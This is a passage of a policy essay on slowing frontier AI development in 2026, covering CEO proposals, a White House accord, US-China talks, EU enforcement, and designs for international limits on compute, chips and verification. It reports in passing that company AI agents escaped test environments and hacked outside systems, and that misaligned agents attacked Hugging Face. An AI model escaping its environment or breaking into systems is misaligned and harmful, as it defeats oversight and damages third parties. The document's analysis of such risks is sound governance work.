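Several heads of leading companies went further in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei, Altman and Musk all said AI development needed to slow down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that racing "at all costs" seemed absurd once one took the stakes seriously.

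Amodei said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because he had seen from the attack on Hugging Face what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He proposed a plan in three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same continuing access as its employees, so that they can check how it trains models as well as the finished products.
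2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with their governments' help.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

The first step is the easiest because a company can take it alone. Evaluators would work inside the company with offices, access badges and company laptops, as bank supervisors sometimes do at the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this at once, and Altman said OpenAI would follow.

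Competition law is an obstacle to the second step because it generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, even for safety. Amodei thinks some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Altman said OpenAI didn't have to wait for a new law or an exemption before acting on safety.

For the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a limit on how fast AI may improve itself would be harder still. He compared this limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other. He argued that countries would give up little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast".

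The leaders disagree about how much power an overseer should have. According to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, Amodei wants a federal agency that could block a release, as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. Hassabis favours a body that the industry pays for and the government supervises, beginning with voluntary reviews. Altman, whose proposal is the most similar to Barrat's, wants an international forum modelled on the atomic agency. The forum would use access to AI models and markets as leverage over countries that refused to take part.

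### A waiting period between models

In November Amodei proposed a more specific limit in an outline for American legislation. After training a frontier model, a company would have to wait before using it to help make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that he recommended 60 to 90 days, and Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) explains that this figure was for the law. Anthropic itself adopted only 14 days, as an experiment it might extend. It had also delayed training its next model.

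A fixed wait matters more as development speeds up. If each new model takes 26 weeks to produce, a 14-day wait adds about 8%. If AI became so good at research that each model needed only a week to build the next, the same wait would triple the time each generation takes. When each model helps build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait allows at most four.

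In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the philosopher and mathematician Olle Häggström compares the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's promise to slowing down to 85. He assumes for the sake of argument that Claude would go through six more generations between the start of self-improvement and a critical level of ability. The 14-day waits would then add at most 84 days in total, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

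Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk, which is a reason to prefer the longer wait. In Häggström's example, Anthropic's 14 days would fall far short of that, though they might stop a sudden runaway. Even the longer wait could add less time than calculated, because a company could keep using its previous model for research in the meantime.

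Amodei doesn't want to stop AI development altogether and says a pause would be neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He would stop if he no longer believed that. He also wants any federal law to be a minimum that individual US states could exceed, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

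*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that this relies too much on slowing down at home. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small, far longer than America's lead over China. They want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, they would want the United States to resume research, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead.

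Lifland and Amodei disagree partly about the technology. If a year or two of work on alignment would be enough, a country with a modest lead could do most of it alone. If it would take ten years, no country has enough of a lead, and rivals would need an agreement.

### What Trump and Sacks object to

President Trump thinks companies should look after safety themselves and the government should not get in their way. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), he has promised not to "stifle" a technology he expects to outdo the Industrial Revolution, and he doesn't want America to lose its lead over China.

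On 29 September he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump compared to a constitution. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as the companies. They undertook to have four layers of control over frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned
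- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members to oversee the rest

They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which could be useful because it gives rivals more chances to learn what the others are doing. But none of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord also creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei said it was only "a start".

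The same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An independent auditor might have taken the warnings more seriously, but under a voluntary accord a company could still ignore the auditor.

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, thinks the alarm is the problem. He told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Even if he were right about the resignation, the companies had already disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems.

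His more serious argument, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, is that companies that want to slow down should do so without asking for anything in return. He wants product liability to discipline developers, and he opposes having the government approve models. Constantin points out that the European Union has also chosen strict liability, with rules due to start on 9 December.

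Sacks is right that no law prevents a company from delaying a model, and OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed models this autumn. He also has reason to be suspicious of companies that ask for regulation when the rules might burden their competitors. But his answer doesn't address the worry that a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one.

Liability would apply to every company at once, which is an advantage over a voluntary pause. But it works best for harms that a company can afford to pay for. A company worth $1.4 trillion, roughly the valuation at which OpenAI was reportedly seeking new funding in September, might survive a bill for a few hundred billion dollars. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be alive to sue the company or receive compensation.

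### The United States and China

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a new AI safety channel, according to a Fortune headline. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) described a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Amodei welcomed the incident hotline and cited the White House's written summary of the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

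The leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke's column *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) contrasts this with China's statement that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more definite agreement that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks included it. Without a text, neither side can show that the other has broken the agreement, or even that both understood it the same way. For example, they could disagree about whether a person who has ten seconds to approve a target is "involved".

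In November 2024 Xi and President Biden reached a narrower but clearer agreement that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts. Like the later promises, it concerned how armed forces use AI and would not have slowed the development of more capable models.

An incident channel is still worth having. If an AI agent broke out of an American company and attacked Chinese computers, the Chinese government might think the attack was deliberate, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline for similar reasons in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. They didn't agree to limit their missiles until nine years later, when both had many more. If AI starts to improve itself rapidly within a few years, as Amodei fears, the United States and China won't have nine years to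 agree on limits.

### The European Union's powers

The European Union relies on law rather than promises. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). The rules also apply to foreign companies that offer models in the EU, so American and Chinese developers don't have to reach an agreement with one another first, and none of them loses European customers by obeying rules that its competitors must obey too.

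A fine of 3% of annual turnover is only about 11 days' revenue, which a company might accept to get ahead. Losing access to customers in 27 countries would be a much stronger deterrent.

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, because their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026). If they are right, the Commission can inspect finished products but has little power over testing, the stage at which the break-ins happened. The law also exempts military uses, and it might not cover a company that kept its strongest model for its own research and never offered it in Europe.

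### How the cases compare

| Attempt | Parties | Could others see a violation? | Cost of restraint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Two that mattered most | Not without inspectors inside the Soviet Union | Very high for both | Never began |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, from 1968 | Almost every country | Often, at declared sites | Low for countries with a protector | Mostly held |
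| Missile limits, 1972 | Two | Yes, by satellite | Low, since both kept their missiles | Held, but warheads multiplied |
| Pause before Asilomar, 1974–75 | A small scientific community | Usually, when researchers published | A few months' delay | Held |
| Biological Weapons Convention, from 1975 | Many countries | Rarely | Low for the United States, high in Soviet eyes | Soviet Union broke it in secret |
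| Slower frontier AI, 2026 | A few American companies, more Chinese ones and their governments | Rarely, while a model stays inside a company | Potentially very high | Voluntary steps and talks |

These cases don't fit well with the common assumption that coordination fails because there are too many parties. The Baruch Plan failed mainly because of two governments, while almost every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Restraint lasted where violations were fairly visible and the parties gave up little by complying. Six cases that differ in many other ways can't establish a general rule, but AI fits both conditions poorly. Outsiders can't see what a company does with an unreleased model, and rivals who expect AI to decide the balance of power will think they have a lot to lose by holding back.

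How hard it is for governments to restrain a dangerous technology depends partly on what they believe about it. Nixon could give up biological weapons because he thought America hardly needed them. Trump has claimed that whoever wins AI wins, which suggests he sees AI more as the superpowers saw the atomic bomb in 1946.

Developers would lose less if they all slowed by the same amount than if they all stopped, because their ranking would stay roughly the same. Amodei's comparison with missile limits is therefore reasonable, but those limits also left countries free to put more warheads on each missile, and limits on AI could leave a similar loophole. Anthropic's waiting period applies to models that advance the frontier. If a law used the same test, a company might release many small improvements, none of which counted as an advance, and immediately use each one to build the next.

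## What an agreement on AI development would have to contain

An agreement to restrain AI would need limits that companies can't easily get around and a way for rivals to check that everyone is following them. Three published designs are meant to provide both.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote the paper, work at MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky founded.

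In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes four institutions that would let development continue under supervision: national regulation, an international AI agency, an agreement controlling advanced chips, and a joint project in which the United States, its allies and companies would train the largest models.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents "Plan A" as a story in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029, companies in many countries then develop AI slowly and in public, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In a July 2026 blog post of the same name, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call Plan A the least bad plan they know of and say it is a recommendation, not a prediction.

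| | Halt (Scher and colleagues) | Four institutions (Belfield) | Plan A (AI Futures Project) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | No large training runs and no research towards superintelligence | No large training runs or releases without a safety review | Slow, joint progress |
| Checks | Chip tracking, inspectors, interviews with researchers | Chip registry, usage reports, audits | All AI research made public, plus verification |
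| Penalty | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | No advanced chips | Destruction of computing capacity |
| First members | United States and China | United States and its allies | United States and China |
| End | When experts agree that alignment methods work | None, since the regulation is permanent | Superintelligence in 2040 |

### What to limit

A company trains a model, uses it internally, and may then release it. An agreement could set limits at any of these stages, or limit how much AI research the company hands over to AI.

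Releases are the easiest to observe, because anyone can see a product on sale. Belfield would eventually let regulators refuse a release until tests show that the model is acceptably safe. But a limit on releases, like the European Union's law, might not cover testing or internal use.

A limit on training can prevent a dangerous model from existing. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using the models they already had.

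That last permission may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues say that governments would have to control how people use models, as well as how they train them, once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe when run or do much of the work of AI research. They wrote their draft around the end of 2025. Less than a year later, OpenAI rated one of its models Critical in hacking ability. An agreement signed now might therefore need the more intrusive controls they hoped to avoid.

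Amodei's proposed waiting period would limit internal use. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) instead proposes limiting the compute that a company spends on making its models more capable. In the paper's example, an agreement reduces this share from 66% of the company's compute to 20%, and serving customers then takes 51%. The company could still earn money from its chips, which makes the limit easier to accept.

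However, a percentage is a weak limit if total compute keeps growing. If a company's total compute doubled every year, then even at 20% it would be doing as much of this research after about 21 months as it did before the limit. The agreement would have to cap the amount of compute used for this research as well as the share. It would also have to define research that makes models more capable, which is hard if Sam Altman is right that much alignment work also makes them more capable.

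AI improves through both more compute and better algorithms, so if an agreement limited only one, AI could still improve through the other. The best choice is probably to limit both training and AI's contribution to AI research.

### How to measure it

Governments have mostly used compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny, because a company knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts but often learns what the model can do only afterwards. By 2024, 10²⁶ operations had become a common threshold. Belfield expected governments to raise it over time so that it would cover only a few of the largest models.

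More recent evidence suggests the compute threshold should be lower. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, thinks better algorithms have improved models more than extra compute has in recent years, though he still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

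Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations since June, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, expects the change to affect the company more than most developers because he believes it trains models more efficiently. The recommendation is more believable because it goes against the company's interest.

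A fixed threshold also gets weaker every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of three times. The table shows how many operations it would take to match a model that takes 10²⁶ today.

| Years from now | If efficiency triples each year | If efficiency rises sixfold each year |
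|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

At the faster rate, a company could match today's model in two years with less than 3% of the compute that a 10²⁶ limit allows. Anthropic's lower threshold would cover such a model for about 15 months, and the 10²⁴ ban would cover it for about two and a half years. A government could lower the threshold every year, but it would have to supervise more and more developers.

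An agreement would eventually have to supervise even very small groups of chips. Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, without monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each does roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, together they do about 5 × 10²³ in a year. With training efficiency rising sixfold a year, in about three years a year-long run on these chips would be enough to match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations.

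Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well. They think governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. A ban on research is hard to justify in a free society, and Scher and colleagues say they dislike it. But they think that without one, governments might eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers.

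These calculations may exaggerate the danger from small computers. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient but a run of 10²⁰ only 1.1 times as efficient. But a single discovery can match years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

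Plan A is especially vulnerable to gains in efficiency because it would make all AI research public. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, argues that publication was supposed to be safe because governments would monitor every group of chips large enough to exploit the algorithms. If frontier models need less than 10²⁶ operations, smaller unmonitored groups may soon be enough. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this figure describes only "most" Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more. That weakens the objection somewhat, but the trend in efficiency would still work against the plan.

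OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested using pretraining loss instead. A language model first learns by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a huge amount of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Researchers often convert the loss into perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words.

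Pachocki proposes that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Unlike a compute threshold, a loss limit would still apply if better algorithms let a company reach that loss with a tenth of the compute.

But Kaplan points out that loss reflects only the first stage of training and leaves out reinforcement learning, where models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could stop the first stage at the limit and then use reinforcement learning to make the same model much more capable. He thinks a complete system would have to compensate for this and other drawbacks.

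Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. These measures are closer to what people fear, but they rely on the company's own records and on judgement about what counts as research. An agreement could use several measures and apply whichever limit a company reached first, because a company that avoided one limit would often reach another.

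### How to check it

Chips are the best thing to check because they are expensive and few companies can make them. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each item controlled by nuclear suppliers has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Governments could register new chips at the factory and track every sale.

They would also have to find the chips that already exist, many of which are unaccounted for. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If a tenth of those chips were in one data centre and each matched an H100, they could do 10²⁶ operations in about 26 days. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China amount to more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, enough for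 about a million H100s with their cooling and other equipment. The estimates may cover different periods and chips, but the gap between them shows how hard it is to count the chips.

Nvidia plans to require non-US companies that rent out its chips to verify where the chips are, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not the building.

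Even a perfect location check would not detect that someone is using a chip from abroad. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that Chinese companies legally rent Nvidia chips in other countries. Inspectors therefore need to know what a chip is doing as well as where it is.

The main task is to distinguish training a new model from running an existing one. Scher and colleagues would begin by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, and later build tamper-resistant monitors into them. Belfield describes a less intrusive method in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to return a solution in time may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

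Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every job, including the chips, user and model involved, and let auditors check the logs. They admit that the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company with a million H100s could still hide the use of 60,000 of them, which is enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in 19 days.

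Inspectors also need to report what they find, which can conflict with commercial secrecy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example. METR had unusually good access to the company and could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and a Chinese official would have little reason to trust an American inspector like that.

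Each side could check the other's compliance by sending its own inspectors, but they would learn some of the other side's secrets. Plan A avoids this problem by not letting companies keep any research secret. This makes compliance easier to check, but it also spreads the efficient algorithms that make small data centres dangerous.

A secret government site would be the hardest to find. Belfield expected that by 2030 a frontier training run could need 5 gigawatts, as much power as a city of a million people, which nobody could hide for long. But a site with 45,000 H100 chips would need only about 60 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary factory. If efficient training continues to produce frontier models, inspectors will have to rely less on satellite pictures and more on spies and whistleblowers.

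### What happens to a party that cheats or leaves

Belfield would deny advanced chips to any country without a certified system for regulating frontier AI. This is a sensible penalty for a country that has to import them, but it would work less well against China, which by June had drafted a $295 billion plan for data centres with 80% domestic chips. James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, says Chinese chipmakers may not be able to produce enough by 2028. The threat of losing foreign chips is therefore stronger now than it is likely to be later.

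Denying a country new chips also doesn't stop it from using the ones it already has. If a country expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s, it could use those chips to do 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. Building a superintelligence would probably take many such runs and a lot of research, but economic sanctions often take months or years to have an effect.

Scher and colleagues considered eliminating AI chips and the factories that make them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild them. They decided against it so that people could keep using today's AI. Under their proposal, governments would respond to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, governments could use other means to disrupt the offending project.

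Plan A makes the final threat explicit and calls it "mutually assured compute destruction". As in nuclear deterrence, a country that broke away from the agreement would risk an attack, in this case on its data centres. This threat is more believable than a nuclear one because the attack could destroy valuable equipment while killing relatively few people. But it would still be an attack on another country's territory, perhaps a nuclear power's, and a false alarm could start a war. The threat would also be useless against a hidden site.

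An agreement also needs rules for countries that leave openly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice. For AI, that would be longer than a single training run but might not give other countries enough time to respond. A better rule would require longer notice, keep inspectors in place during that period, and make the departing country return or seal any chips it had received under the agreement.

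### Who has to take part

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the limits elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore propose starting with these two countries, which would use their influence to bring in the rest by offering access to AI infrastructure to countries that join and imposing sanctions on those that refuse.

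China would want more from an agreement than a promise of safety. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to use the threat of throttling China's progress to get a deal that restrains both sides. The threat might persuade China to negotiate, but it also gives China another reason to make its own chips.

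Belfield's joint project begins with America's allies and leaves agreements with adversaries until the last phase. If it succeeded before then, China would be in the position that Salib says it won't accept. Plan A offers more, because dozens of companies around the world would catch up with the frontier. The United States would then lose its lead, which American leaders have said they want to keep. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposal has the same drawback.

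Governments would have to bind the companies through national law. Belfield thought regulating five to ten very large companies would be enough, because frontier training would soon cost billions of dollars. But at a rough rental price of $2.50 an hour for an H100, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $70 million. Although developers spend much more on experiments and staff, more of them could afford a run of that size than Belfield expected.

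A strict limit on training would hurt makers of open-weight models most. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴, so the ban proposed by Scher and colleagues would prevent either company from training a similar model. The United States and China would have to impose the limit on their own developers, several of which compete mainly by giving models away.

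The limit would do little about copies that people have already downloaded. Sixteen H100s can do 10²² operations in about a week, so the same draft would let anyone use them for that long to retrain a downloaded model without permission, for example to remove its safeguards. An agreement would therefore have to cover dangerous open-weight models before they are published, though exempting weaker ones would give their makers and users less reason to oppose it.

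### Whether competition law allows it

American antitrust law is stricter about an agreement among companies to delay than about one company's decision to wait, because customers have no alternative when every company delays.

Four subscribers to AI services have already sued on these grounds. According to Slashdot's *Lawsuit Says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI And Google Made Illegal Agreement* (2026), they allege that the companies broke the law by agreeing to slow AI development, and they want to sue on behalf of other customers too. The companies' leaders had publicly called for a slowdown that month. These public statements don't prove an agreement, but the case shows that discussing one is legally risky.

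In September Amodei asked for rivals to be allowed to coordinate a slower pace. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption together, according to Godoy (2026) in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thought the combination could protect the leading companies from challengers. The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), critics on the other side of politics, called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

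An agreement between AI companies could reduce competition, but whether it does depends on its terms. A limit on the most capable models can make the market more competitive by giving smaller companies time to catch up. Requiring every developer to buy an expensive licence would make it less competitive.

Most of the antitrust experts who responded in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law, but many wanted official guidance. Several said courts can already distinguish real safety cooperation from an excuse to limit competition. The Chamber, a business lobby group, chose the experts, so their answers don't measure opinion across the profession.

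One of the experts raised a serious legal difficulty. Courts usually judge cooperation by its effects on competition, and a lower risk of catastrophe is not an effect on competition. In a 1978 case the expert cites, an engineers' society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. AI companies that agreed to slow down for safety might have to make a similar argument.

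The companies could ask the Justice Department to state in a business review letter whether it intends to challenge their plan. That would help, but customers could still sue. The companies could also adopt limits individually, as Pachocki suggests, although a court might still find an agreement if they exchanged promises. The safest solution is for a government to impose the same limit on every company by law, because then the companies don't have to agree on anything.

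### Sharing the benefits and ending the limits

A country that is behind in AI gives up its chance to catch up when it accepts a limit, and will want something in return. Belfield's international agency, like the IAEA, would monitor compliance but also promote research and help its members share the benefits of AI. Scher and colleagues would leave existing AI in use and exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars. A country hoping for new medicines from more capable AI might still find that too little in return, unless it also feared superintelligence.

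The agreement would also have to include conditions for ending the limits. Scher and colleagues suggest keeping the limits until alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving problems and there is an established consensus that their methods would work on a superintelligence. They would also want strong protection against misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to continue the work. World leaders could add other conditions, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment.

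It would be hard to say when anyone had met these conditions, because researchers couldn't test their methods on stronger models while the ban lasted. Pachocki's milestones would partly avoid this problem, because companies would move up one limit at a time and learn from each new model. But if a dangerous ability appeared suddenly between two limits, the warning might come too late.

Much would also depend on what happens if the members can't agree. If the limits lasted until both the United States and China voted to lift them, either country could prolong them indefinitely. Either could instead end the limits after five years if renewing them required both votes. People who think a mistake would be irreversible should prefer the first rule, though governments may be more willing to sign under the second.

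### Which design fits which danger

If haste is the main danger, slowing development is enough. Companies would have time to test each model and fix its faults, and people would still get most of the benefits. Belfield's institutions and Plan A are both based on the assumption that developers can eventually make very capable AI safe if they have enough time and supervision.

If nobody can make a superintelligence safe with present methods, slower development only postpones the disaster. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they want an agreement that could last for decades. The AI Futures Project agrees that people would lose control in a race, but expects about a decade of careful, public work to prevent that.

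In the earlier example where care can deal with half of the hazard, ending the race cuts the risk from 45% to 30%. A halt would also avoid the remaining 30% while it lasted, but governments would have to be willing to adopt it. If, to use invented numbers, pacing had a 50% chance of being adopted and a halt had a 10% chance, pacing would lower the risk by 7.5 percentage points on average and a halt by at most 4.5.

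Neither proposal is close to adoption. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement doesn't exist. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) says he and his colleagues are still very uncertain about the best strategy, and he lists questions about whether their plan is feasible.

Governments that were unsure could begin by pacing development and halt it if alignment research went badly. Plan A's openness makes it difficult to keep that option, since nobody can withdraw an algorithm after publishing it. Showing new research only to inspectors would be safer in this respect, but would bring back the problem of trust.

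The designs have much more in common in their first steps. Scher and colleagues would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures, while Belfield would begin by having companies notify governments of large training runs. Both would need a reliable record of where the chips are. Governments could start compiling this record before deciding between pacing and a halt, and they will have more chips to find the longer they wait.
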